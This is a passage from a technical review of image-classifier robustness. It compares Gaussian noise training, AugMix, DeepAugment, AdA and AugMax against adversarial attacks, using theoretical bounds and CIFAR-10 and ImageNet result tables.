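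The formula can also be far off for a single picture. The classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of one ImageNet panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. A half-space at 0.024 would contain about 38% of the noisy copies, so the indri region is probably much narrower.

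### What the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality bounds

For noisy pictures Ford and colleagues could drop the assumption of a flat boundary. Take one clean picture x₀ and let q be the distribution of its noisy copies. If a share μ of these copies, less than half, falls in the error set, then

$$\operatorname{median}_{x\sim q}\,d(x,E)\ \le\ -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

This is a form of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975 about how probability spreads outwards from a set. It holds for every classifier, whatever its architecture or training, and half-spaces attain equality. The more general form is

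$$P_{x\sim q}\big(d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)$$

If a classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of a misclassified image, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5 of one.

These distances are measured from a noisy copy, but benchmark attacks start from the clean picture. The error rate in noise reveals very little about the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. For example, a network could be right everywhere within distance 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 picture and wrong everywhere beyond that. At σ = 0.1 it would fail on about 1% of noisy copies, yet no attack of length 5 could fool it on the clean picture. Another network might make mistakes only inside a tiny ball at distance 0.01 from the picture. Its error rate in noise would be practically zero, but an attacker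 would need a change of only 0.01.

The inequality also puts an upper bound on robustness. A high error rate in noise guarantees that mistakes are close to the noisy copies, but a low error rate doesn't guarantee that they are far away. Noise training needs that second guarantee to work as a defence. Lowering μ raises the bound, but a network's robustness may still be well below it.

Ford and colleagues tested five models by running 200 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies of every test image. For all five, the median distance to the mistakes PGD found was close to the ceiling. PGD can miss the nearest mistake, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter.

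Robustness to small changes and accuracy in noise don't always rise together. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small L-infinity changes, but its accuracy in noise at σ = 0.3 is 78.2%, against 96.9% for a network with standard training. The adversarially trained network apparently learned to threshold the pixel values, which removes small changes and has little to do with a flat boundary.

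### Corruption coverage and the average loss

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, analysed an idealised version of DeepAugment. They assume that there are two classes, that the family of networks contains one that labels every clean picture correctly, and that training finds the best network for the training data.

Corruptions at test time come from an unknown distribution α, while DeepAugment trains on corruptions from its own distribution β. The corruption-coverage assumption has two parts.

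- Any set of corruptions that has positive probability under α also has positive probability under β.
- No corruption that β can produce changes the true label of a picture.

Under this assumption, idealised DeepAugment is consistent, meaning that the trained network's expected error on corruptions from α goes to zero as the number of training pictures n goes to infinity. The network can't keep failing on a set of corruptions with positive probability under α, because that set also has positive probability under β. Enough training samples will therefore include corruptions from it, and the failures will raise the training loss.

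Calian and colleagues proposed a different method, AdversarialAugment or AdA, which uses gradient steps to search for the damaged network weights that hurt the classifier most. The two idealised objectives differ in how they treat the corruptions of each picture:

$$\text{DeepAugment:}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(c_{\phi_i}(x_i)),y_i\big),\quad \phi_i\sim\beta$$

$$\text{AdA:}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{\phi\sim\beta}\,L\big(f(c_{\phi}(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

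Here c_φ is an image-to-image network with weights φ that corrupts the picture. The essential supremum, ess sup, is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero. It is the worst-case loss, ignoring any set of corruptions that has probability zero.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) introduces another measure between the average and the worst case, the ρ-essential supremum. It is the highest loss that remains after leaving out the worst share ρ of the changes. The table compares the measures for one picture, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and the changes are drawn from a continuous distribution.

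| Where the network fails | Average loss | ρ-ess sup, ρ = 1% | Essential supremum | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 5% of the changes | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On 0.5% of the changes | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At one single point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row hardly matters for ordinary networks, since their error regions usually have some volume. The second row is the common case, where the average loss is almost zero but an attacker still succeeds. Robey and colleagues say that augmentation schemes based on average loss have failed to make classifiers robust enough to small changes.

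Consistency doesn't close this gap, because it holds only in the limit of infinite data. With finite n, a classifier can have an average loss close to zero and still fail occasionally on every picture. DeepAugment also samples its corruptions sparsely. It uses each set of distorted weights for about 20 images, so one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images uses around 64,000 sets per image-to-image network. Calian and colleagues note that DeepAugment's success depends on how the probabilities under α compare with those under β, since corruptions that are common at test time but rare in training get little weight. They describe DeepAugment as minimising only a proxy for the expected loss under α, whereas AdA minimises an upper bound on that loss.

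Attacks also violate the coverage assumption. In the theory, α is fixed before training, but an attacker picks a single change for each picture afterwards. A continuous β can't cover a distribution concentrated on a single change, because β gives each point probability zero.

Random augmentation may also miss the attacker's changes altogether. An AugMix picture depends on at most twelve continuous numbers: nine strengths for its operations, two free mixing weights and the blending number m. All the AugMix versions of a CIFAR-10 photograph therefore form a set of at most twelve dimensions in a space of 3,072, and almost every change an attacker could make is outside it. Gaussian noise covers every direction, but very large noise can turn any picture into any other, which breaks the requirement that corruptions preserve labels, as Calian and colleagues acknowledge.

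They therefore prove a version for inexact coverage. If a share γ of pictures is too close to the true class boundary, and the covered corruptions Φ₁ have probability α(Φ₁) at test time, then AdA's expected error in the limit of infinite data is at most γ + 1 − α(Φ₁). With 2% of pictures too close to the boundary and 95% of corruptions covered, the bound is 7%. The bound is reassuring when corruptions such as fog and snow occur at random, but it does not hold against an attacker who can choose the uncovered 5% every time.

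Calian and colleagues took 640 pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images and searched for weights that make EDSR or CAE reproduce each corruption. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, EDSR's reproductions averaged 0.91 and CAE's 0.84. The clear failures were snow and brightness. This shows that suitable weights exist for most corruptions, but not that DeepAugment's random distortions would often produce them, and the test didn't include adversarial changes.

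Another of their experiments compares random draws with a search over the same set of EDSR weights. Error on CIFAR-10-C was 28.35% with random draws, hardly better than the 29.37% of standard training, and 15.47% with a search of ten gradient steps. Searching helped even though the test corruptions were not chosen to fool the network. Well-designed random distortions can also do well on that test, since DeepAugment's hand-picked ones reached 11.94% error. However, DeepAugment had 0% accuracy under L2 attacks of norm 1 on CIFAR-10.

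### How many random copies a margin takes

Neither consistency nor coverage tells us how much data is enough. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, give an answer for simple classifiers. The margin is the smallest distance from a training picture to the boundary. They add random changes of fixed length r to the training pictures, then ask what margin every linear classifier that fits the enlarged dataset must have. With M added copies in d dimensions, the guaranteed margin is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

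$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 200 passes, with fresh noise each time, produces 10 million noisy copies. For d = 3,072 and δ = 5%, the square root is 0.11, so the guaranteed margin is at most 11% of the noise length r. A margin close to r would take on the order of 10⁶⁶⁷ copies.

A second result from the same paper is more favourable. If the noise is much longer than the margin we want, by a factor of up to roughly √(d/ln N) for N copies per picture, a number of copies proportional to n·d² guarantees a constant fraction of the best possible margin. This gap between noise length and margin matches the half-space formula, under which noise of length 5.5 controls mistakes at a fraction of that distance. Polynomial growth is far better than exponential, but for CIFAR-10 n·d² is still about 5 × 10¹¹, before the constants. If the noise is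 too long, copies from different classes mix and no linear classifier can separate them.

The theorems cover linear classifiers and ones Rajput and colleagues call "respectful", which give one label to everything between nearby training images of the same class. Deep networks don't have to behave that way. The theorems also concern the worst classifier that fits the data, and gradient descent may well find a better one. They show how little random copies can guarantee, but they don't predict what a trained network will do.

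### Frequencies and where the network is sensitive

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies are fine detail such as edges and grain. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) uses this description to explain why noise training helps with some corruptions and hurts on others.

Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity by adding one wave pattern at a time to test images, at a fixed L2 length (4 on CIFAR-10), and recording the error rate for each frequency. The network with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but did somewhat worse than standard training at the very lowest. When they added random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the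 standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

Natural images have most of their content at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail long before it obscures broad structure, and a network trained on noisy images comes to rely on the broad structure. Corruptions that change that structure then lower its accuracy more. Ford and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10-C's most severe contrast corruption, where noise training at σ = 0.1 lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 19.4%.

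The account works less well at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on additive noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption. The network was less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on the most severe fog was 46%, compared with 74% for standard training. Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies is evidently not enough to prepare a network for that corruption.

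Noise training may not block adversarial attacks, even if those attacks consist of fine grain. One reason is that the sensitivity maps test each wave separately, while an attacker combines them. Suppose a network's score were a linear function of the picture, and each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 independent wave patterns moved it by s per unit of length. A single wave of length 4 would move the score by 4s. An attack of length 0.5, spread evenly over all the waves with the most harmful sign for each, would move it by 0.5 × √3072 × s, or about 28s. If noise training cut the sensitivity sevenfold at every frequency, this attack would still move the score by about 4s, as much as the single wave did before training.

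An attacker can also move to other frequencies. If training removes the sensitivity to fine grain, the gradient that PGD follows points towards whatever sensitivity remains. Yin and colleagues found this shift when they ran PGD on a standard network and an adversarially trained one. On the standard network, the attack's changes were spread about evenly over the frequencies, which is a lot of high-frequency content compared with a natural image, while on the adversarially trained network they were mostly at low frequencies. They also pointed out that the standard network isn't robust at any frequency except perhaps the very lowest, so an attacker who searched only low frequencies should easily find mistakes. They use this to explain why JPEG compression, which strips fine detail from images, failed as a defence.

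### Later disputes over high frequencies

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) later questioned whether adversarial changes are a high-frequency phenomenon at all. Maiya and colleagues modified PGD and AutoAttack to use only selected frequencies. On CIFAR-10 with standard training, the high-frequency attacks were more successful. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with smaller pictures, the attacks worked mainly through low and middle frequencies even before any adversarial training. Accuracy also depended more on low frequencies for ImageNet than for the other two datasets. When networks were trained with 90% of the lowest-frequency components removed, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

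Their frequency limits are not exact for L-infinity attacks, because taking the sign of the gradient leaks some low-frequency content into higher frequencies. They also dispute a claim they attribute to Yin and colleagues, that training on low-frequency changes doesn't make a network robust to those frequencies. Yin and colleagues reported that training on fog noise improved robustness to low-frequency waves but reduced accuracy on fog itself, so the two papers disagree less on this point than it seems.

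*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also supports the view that the vulnerable frequencies depend on the dataset, but it differs on CIFAR-10, where it found networks vulnerable at both low and high frequencies. Tiny ImageNet networks were again much more vulnerable at low frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, report that the frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on its training method and architecture.

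The dispute matters for noise training because its gains are at high frequencies. A survey, *It Is All About Data* (2023), lists greater vulnerability to low-frequency changes as a drawback of both Gaussian noise and adversarial training. If attacks on ImageNet networks mostly use the lower frequencies, as Maiya and colleagues found, then noise training on ImageNet mostly improves robustness at the frequencies the attacker needs least. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks do better against standard training, so the frequency account gives more reason to expect noise training to help at small radii.

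## Experiments that train AugMix and DeepAugment models under one recipe and attack them

Determining how much AugMix and DeepAugment help at small radii requires experiments on networks that share an architecture and training recipe. Otherwise, a difference under attack could come from the architecture or the recipe. Calian and colleagues used such networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to compare AdA, their method of searching for the worst distortion, with standard training, AugMix and DeepAugment.

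### The shared recipe and the attacks

Calian and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in a single codebase, with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule for every method. They trained for 300 passes over the data on CIFAR-10 and 90 on ImageNet. To save computing time, they shrank each 224×224 ImageNet training crop to 128×128. When they combined methods, they started from DeepAugment's saved images, then applied the usual crops and flips, and finally AugMix.

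On CIFAR-10 they also adversarially trained some networks, with a radius of 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. These networks indicate how robust the same architecture can be when trained directly against the attack.

The CIFAR-10 attacks combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which runs PGD towards each wrong class in turn. The ImageNet attacks used only PGD, with 100 steps and 10 restarts. AutoAttack might lower the ImageNet accuracies further.

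Calian and colleagues describe AugMix only as the last step of image processing and don't state whether their AugMix runs used the Jensen-Shannon loss. Their AugMix network has 12.26% error on CIFAR-10-C, compared with the 10.90% they quote for AugMix with the loss, though the 10.90% figure may be for a different architecture. If they left the loss out, their results could understate AugMix's performance.

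### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

All figures in the table are percentages. The CIFAR-10-C column gives error, so lower is better there, and the last three columns give robust accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C error | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.17 | 29.37 | 17.37 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| AugMix | 96.09 | 12.26 | 42.26 | 7.17 | 0.13 |
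| DeepAugment | 92.60 | 11.94 | 60.16 | 23.55 | 3.46 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 95.42 | 7.99 | 62.78 | 23.21 | 2.87 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 96.17 | 24.59 | 48.10 | 6.86 | 0.01 |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 86.08 | 23.64 | 82.32 | 78.20 | 51.66 |
| L2 adversarial training | 91.02 | 17.42 | 85.98 | 79.77 | 67.06 |

At 1/255, DeepAugment more than triples the accuracy of standard training, and AugMix more than doubles it. Both lose most of this accuracy at 2/255, where DeepAugment drops 37 points. The network with L-infinity adversarial training drops only 4 points over the same step.

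DeepAugment's accuracy falls from 60% at 1/255 to 3% at an L2 radius of 0.5 because the L2 attack is much larger. It can make every L-infinity change of 2/255 and many others, so accuracy at L2 0.5 can't be higher than accuracy at 2/255. The L2 results are best read as a continuation of the same decline. At an L2 radius of 1.0, AugMix and DeepAugment have 0.00% accuracy, separately and together, while the adversarially trained networks in the table keep 16.64% and 30.73%.

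Corruption error does not predict adversarial robustness well in these experiments. AugMix and DeepAugment have almost the same error on CIFAR-10-C, but their robust accuracy differs by 18 points at a radius of 1/255. L-infinity adversarial training gives about twice their corruption error but far higher accuracy under every attack. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment cuts corruption error by a third compared with DeepAugment alone, but changes robust accuracy by less than 3 points at any radius.

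### Clean accuracy and the weak baseline

The standard network in this experiment has a clean accuracy of only 91.17%, almost five points below AugMix's, whereas the two were about equal in the original AugMix paper. An image that a network misclassifies before any attack counts as a failure at every radius, so some of AugMix's advantage under attack comes from its higher clean accuracy.

The extra images that AugMix classifies correctly without an attack can account for at most 4.9 of the 24.9 points it gains at 1/255. Of the images that each network classifies correctly without an attack, 19% are still classified correctly at 1/255 with standard training, 44% with AugMix and 65% with DeepAugment.

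There may be a larger indirect effect. Low clean accuracy could mean that the recipe suits standard training badly, and a better recipe might have improved accuracy under small attacks too. The row for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) supports this. Like standard training, SAM augments images only with crops and flips, but it updates the weights differently. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights for which nearby weights also give a low loss.

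SAM reaches 96.17% clean accuracy, almost the same as AugMix. Its robust accuracy at 1/255 is 48.10%, six points higher than AugMix's, and at 2/255 they are level. So a method with no corruption augmentation can match AugMix's gains at these radii. SAM had an advantage in this comparison, because Calian and colleagues trained five versions with different step sizes and reported the one with the best robust accuracy on the training set.

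SAM also fits poorly with the idea that fewer errors in noise mean more distant adversarial examples. It misclassifies 58.5% of images with Gaussian noise, worse than standard training (49.8%) and much worse than AugMix (27.3%), yet it beats both under attack at 1/255. Ford and colleagues found the link between noise errors and distance for individual images, at noise levels they picked for each image, so a network with a lower average error on a noise benchmark needn't have more distant adversarial examples.

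DeepAugment's gain is harder to attribute to the baseline. Its clean accuracy is only 1.4 points above standard training, but its accuracy at 1/255 is 43 points higher, and it beats SAM by 12 points at 1/255 and 17 at 2/255. It also has the lowest Gaussian noise error of the four, 12.5%.

### AugMix against better-trained baselines

Two other experiments compare AugMix with a standard network of nearly equal clean accuracy. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) introduces another augmentation method and compares it with AugMix under PGD attack. It reports error rates, which the table converts to accuracies. *AugRmixAT* (2022) compares AugMix with adversarial training at close to the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation radius.

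| Experiment (CIFAR-10) | L-infinity radius | Attack | Clean accuracy, standard / AugMix (%) | Robust accuracy, standard / AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calian and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 2/255 | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | 91.17 / 96.09 | 0.47 / 7.17 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Wide ResNet 40-4 | 2/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 95.6 / 95.7 | 8.7 / 13.2 |
| *AugRmixAT*, Wide ResNet 34-10 | 0.031 (7.9/255) | PGD, 20 steps | 96.06 / 96.49 | 0.76 / 0.23 |

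AugMix still gains 4.5 points at 2/255 in the second experiment, where clean accuracy is equal. Hendrycks and colleagues left out AugMix's Jensen-Shannon loss because it needs at least three times the memory per batch, so this gain comes from the altered images alone. Their attack was weaker than AutoAttack, so the true accuracies may be lower and the gap between them may differ.

The Cutout and AutoAugment baselines both raised clean accuracy above standard training, to 96.4% and 96.1%, but lowered accuracy under PGD, to 4.0% and 4.9%. Higher clean accuracy evidently doesn't improve accuracy under attack by itself. If SAM's advantage comes from its recipe, the cause is something more specific than higher clean accuracy.

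PixMix itself did best in these experiments, with 17.9% at 2/255. It blends a training photograph, up to four times, with altered copies of that photograph or with structurally complex pictures, namely fractals and feature visualisations. Feature visualisations are images computed to make particular neurons in a network respond strongly. Each blend is additive or multiplicative.

On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, Hendrycks and colleagues varied the pictures that PixMix mixed in. Accuracy under the same attack was 3.2% for standard training, 3.3% when PixMix blended photographs only with altered copies of themselves, 4.5% with fractals, and 8.5% with feature visualisations, which are pictures computed from a neural network. It reached 9.4% when they computed new visualisations during training from the network being trained. The differences are small, but the pictures computed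 from a neural network helped most.

AugMix loses its advantage over standard training at a perturbation size of 0.031 (about 7.9/255). *AugRmixAT* also reports accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-100, where AugMix kept 0.38% and standard training 0.55%, and on Tiny ImageNet, where they kept 0.03% and 0.00%. Differences this small between AugMix and standard training are probably noise. Adversarial training with PGD kept 51.11% on CIFAR-10, 26.48% on CIFAR-100 and 12.64% on Tiny ImageNet.

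The number of PGD steps affects the results. With 10 steps instead of 20, the model with standard training appears to keep 5.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the AugMix model 4.01%. Each step changes a pixel value by at most 0.003, so 10 steps can change it by at most 0.030, just short of the attack radius.

### ImageNet

In Calian and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, clean accuracies are close, with standard training slightly ahead, so a weak baseline can't inflate the gains. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under 100-step PGD with 10 restarts.

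| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.88 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 15.40 | 1.82 |
| AugMix | 74.25 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 13.18 | 1.74 |
| DeepAugment | 72.25 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 18.16 | 3.61 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 71.57 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 16.07 | 2.44 |

AugMix gains nothing at any of these radii. DeepAugment gains about three points at L2 0.5 and half a point at L-infinity 1/255. Hendrycks and colleagues found that accuracy fell to zero at 2/255 for every ImageNet method in their main comparison, including AugMix, PixMix and training on stylized images.

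Calian and colleagues write that neither AugMix nor DeepAugment alone resists L2 attacks on either dataset, with robust accuracy below 4% "across the board", but that both have non-trivial resistance to L-infinity attacks. Both claims are right for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the L2 claim is right at L2 1.0 but wrong at L2 0.5, where AugMix and DeepAugment keep 13.18% and 18.16% accuracy. The L-infinity claim is also wrong on ImageNet, where both methods are below 1%.

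Standard training has 15.40% accuracy at L2 0.5, so the accuracy at that radius doesn't come from the augmentation. It comes from the radius being small for a large image. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224×224 photograph alters each pixel value by about a third of 1/255, compared with roughly 2/255 on a CIFAR-10 image.

Comparing these radii requires knowing the image size during the attack. Calian and colleagues label their ImageNet results 128×128, the size of the training crops, but their appendix describes evaluation on 224×224 crops. The results fit 224×224 better. At 128×128, an L-infinity change of 1/255 has an L2 length of at most 0.87, so an L2 attack with a radius of 1.0 could make any such change, and true accuracy at L2 1.0 could not exceed true accuracy at 1/255. But in every row of the table, accuracy is higher at L2 1.0 than at 1/255, for example 1.82% against 0.23%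 for standard training. This is possible at 224×224, where the L-infinity change can have an L2 length of up to 1.52. Another possible explanation is that the images were 128×128 and the L2 attack was too weak to find many of the changes.

DeepAugment's large gain on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255 nearly vanishes on ImageNet, probably in large part because that radius allows perturbations with a greater L2 length on full-size photographs. This doesn't explain why AugMix also shows no gain at L2 0.5, where standard training keeps enough accuracy for an improvement to show.

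### Searching for the worst distortion

AdA adds the gradient search of adversarial training to the kind of distortion DeepAugment uses, and so offers a test of whether the search is the missing ingredient. For each picture x it looks for the small change δ to the weights φ of an image-to-image network c that raises the classifier's loss the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_{2,\phi}\le\nu} L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big),\qquad \|\delta\|_{2,\phi}=\max_{k}\frac{\|\delta_k\|_2}{\|\phi_k\|_2}$$

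The index k runs over the layers of the image-to-image network. The limit ν was 0.015 for the EDSR and CAE networks on CIFAR-10, so the length of the change to each layer's weights could be at most 1.5% of the length of the weights themselves. One training step goes as follows.

1. Start from a random change to the weights, within the limit.
2. Pass the photograph through the altered image-to-image network and then through the classifier, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the change.
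3. Move every weight by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, as PGD does with pixel values.
4. Scale back the change in any layer that exceeds the limit. Repeat from step 2, for ten rounds on CIFAR-10 or three on ImageNet.
5. If the resulting picture differs too much from the photograph on a measure of structural similarity, blend it with the photograph to bring it back.
6. Update the classifier on the picture.

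Calian and colleagues tried four image-to-image networks. Two of them, EDSR and CAE, are the ones DeepAugment uses. The others are a U-Net trained to fill in missing pixels and a VQ-VAE, which compresses images into a limited set of codes. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent.

| AdA network | Clean accuracy | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 92.56 | 43.78 | 10.66 | 0.13 |
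| VQ-VAE | 78.30 | 41.42 | 18.42 | 5.87 |
| CAE | 75.18 | 57.11 | 40.92 | 22.96 |
| EDSR | 93.37 | 72.41 | 41.13 | 9.28 |
| EDSR, with DeepAugment | 91.17 | 76.63 | 56.33 | 26.31 |
| VQ-VAE, with DeepAugment | 77.79 | 1.60 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| EDSR, with DeepAugment and AugMix | 94.92 | 77.72 | 49.95 | 18.63 |

The search appears to help. AdA with EDSR beats DeepAugment by 12 points at 1/255 and 18 at 2/255, with similar clean accuracy but higher corruption error. AdA with EDSR and DeepAugment combined has the same clean accuracy as the standard network, 91.17%, so clean accuracy doesn't explain why it scores 76.63% at 1/255 and the standard network scores 17.37%.

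This still doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because DeepAugment differs from AdA in other ways, such as its more drastic hand-written operations and its fixed set of saved images. Calian and colleagues' comparison of random draws with a ten-step search would be a better test, but they reported only clean and corruption error for it.

The choice of image-to-image network seems to matter as much as the adversarial search over its weights. CAE and VQ-VAE remove fine detail, and on 32×32 images even small changes to their weights cause severe blurring, which probably explains the low clean accuracy of classifiers trained with them. A classifier trained with VQ-VAE and DeepAugment had 1.60% accuracy at 1/255, much worse than standard training. EDSR keeps fine detail. Calian and colleagues believe that small changes to the early layers of an image-to-image network can act much like small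 changes to the input pixels, which would make AdA a loose form of ordinary adversarial training.

AdA's robustness also drops quickly as the attack radius grows. The network in the last row of the table has 49.95% accuracy at 2/255 and, according to the appendix, 13.88% at 4/255. DeepAugment alone has 23.55% at 2/255, so it would probably be close to zero at 4/255. Calian and colleagues cite a perceptual adversarial training method that has 28.7% accuracy at 8/255. It searches over the pixels directly and limits the change with a neural network's measure of visual similarity.

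Adding AugMix to AdA lowered robust accuracy for every image-to-image network except the U-Net. With CAE, for example, it fell from 57.11% to 42.28% at 1/255. This may be because AugMix comes after the search, so its random operations and blending can undo part of the change that the search found.

On ImageNet, AdA with EDSR raised accuracy at 1/255 from 0.23% to 6.15%, and combining it with DeepAugment raised it to 12.83%. The combination reached 42.67% at L2 0.5, against 15.40% for standard training, and its clean accuracy was only 1.3 points lower. At 2/255, its accuracy was only 1.16%.

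### Searching over AugMix's mixing weights

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) adds a worst-case search to AugMix. It draws the operations, their strengths and the chain lengths at random, as AugMix does, then uses gradient steps to find the three mixing weights w and the blending number m that raise the loss most. The search stops as soon as the network misclassifies the picture. The classification loss weights the original photograph and the AugMax picture equally, and a Jensen-Shannon term compares both with an ordinary AugMix picture.

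Wang and colleagues use "robustness accuracy" to mean average accuracy over the 15 corruption types, not accuracy under adversarial attack, and they report no PGD or AutoAttack results for AugMix or AugMax. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMax raised that average from 89.08% for AugMix to 92.11% on their largest network, which also had a new kind of normalisation layer.

They ran only a spatial attack, which tries ten random shifts and rotations of each CIFAR-10 image and counts the image as correct only if the network classifies all ten versions correctly. Accuracy was 30.30% with standard training, 54.30% with AugMix and 63.20% with AugMax. AugMix trains on shifts and rotations, so this attack is closer to its training than an attack on individual pixel values would be.

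AugMax also searches over only three free numbers per image, because its mixing weights must add up to 1. By comparison, AdA with EDSR adjusts about 1.37 million weights, and PGD on a CIFAR-10 image adjusts 3,072 pixel values. There is therefore little reason to expect AugMax to protect a network against pixel attacks much better than AugMix does.

A wider search within AugMix's own operations did worse on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues tried a version that also searched for the worst-case strengths of the operations and added a stronger spatial distortion. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 38.65%, compared with 48.46% for standard training and 62.67% for AugMix. Its accuracy on clean images was 21 points lower than with standard training.

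### Adding pixel attacks to AugMix

If AugMix's random changes don't cover the attacker's, one option is to train on both. Wang and colleagues tried a simple version of this on CIFAR-100, with AugMix and PGD images. Compared with AugMix alone, clean accuracy fell from 78.23% to 61.68%, and accuracy on corrupted images fell from 62.67% to 51.39%. They did not report the combined method's accuracy under PGD.

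The AugRmixAT method combines them through the loss. It makes an AugMix copy and a PGD copy of each training image, then blends each version with the matching version of another image. The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(x',y')+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{JS}(x',\bar{x}')+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{JS}(x',\hat{x}')$$

Here x′ is the blended original with its blended label y′, x̄′ is the AugMix version and x̂′ the PGD version, and JS compares the network's predictions for the two pictures. With both λ set to 1, *AugRmixAT* reports 98.17% clean accuracy and 53.21% under 20-step PGD at 0.031, compared with 87.06% and 51.11% for PGD adversarial training. This combination of clean accuracy and robustness would be remarkable, and it needs checking with AutoAttack, which the experiments did not include.

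On a smaller network, raising either weight improved one kind of robustness and reduced the other. Raising λ₁, the weight on agreement with the AugMix picture, from 1 to 5 increased accuracy on corrupted images from 89.28% to 91.05% but reduced accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.23% to 39.00%. Raising λ₂, the weight on agreement with the PGD picture, from 1 to 32 increased accuracy under PGD from 49.23% to 54.86% but reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 89.28% to 76.41% and clean accuracy from 96.91% to 84.81%.

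## Experiments with noise-trained models, from random to adversarial noise

Gaussian noise training adds noise that doesn't depend on the network, while adversarial training attacks the network at every step. A method between these two can search for the noise distribution that fools the network most often and then train on random noise drawn from it.

### Measured distances to the nearest mistake

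Ford and colleagues tested robustness to both random and adversarial noise on CIFAR-10. They compared a network with standard training, one trained on Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.4, and the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released. To test the half-space formula, they measured the noise level that causes a 1% error rate on each image and the L2 distance to the nearest error that PGD found. On ImageNet they compared only standard and noise training, because no robust ImageNet model was publicly available.

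On average, noise training and adversarial training both raised the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest mistake, though noise training raised the noise level more and adversarial training raised the distance more. The half-space formula fitted the standard and noise-trained networks well but underestimated the distance for the adversarially trained one. PGD searched only up to a distance of 1, so the true gap for that network may be larger than the plots show.

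The formula is more accurate for typical images than for individual ones. Each point in the plots is the median of 50 images, which hides cases like the panda photograph, where an attack found a mistake at about a tenth of the predicted distance. For one CIFAR-10 image, the standard network misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest mistake is at a distance of 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. For another image, the formula predicted 0.081, and a PGD attack aimed at one class found a mistake at 0.159.

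Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the noisy copies of the first image that the network misclassified. A single noisy copy at σ = 0.05 is about 2.8 away from the original, but the average was only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. Averaging mostly cancels the random parts of the noise and leaves the part that the misclassified copies share, which points towards the boundary. Random noise and PGD therefore seem to find the same region of mistakes, with PGD finding a point much closer to the original.

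They then ran PGD with 100 steps at fixed radii. Noise training improved accuracy under attack, but by less than adversarial training did. According to the half-space formula, an ImageNet network may misclassify at most 3 in 10 million noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.6 if the nearest mistake is to be at the usual L2 radius of 3. But a network trained with noise up to that level misclassified 40.3% of noisy test images.

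Ford and colleagues suggest using accuracy in noise to check new defences. They tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check is useful, but a defence that works can fail it, as Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network does.

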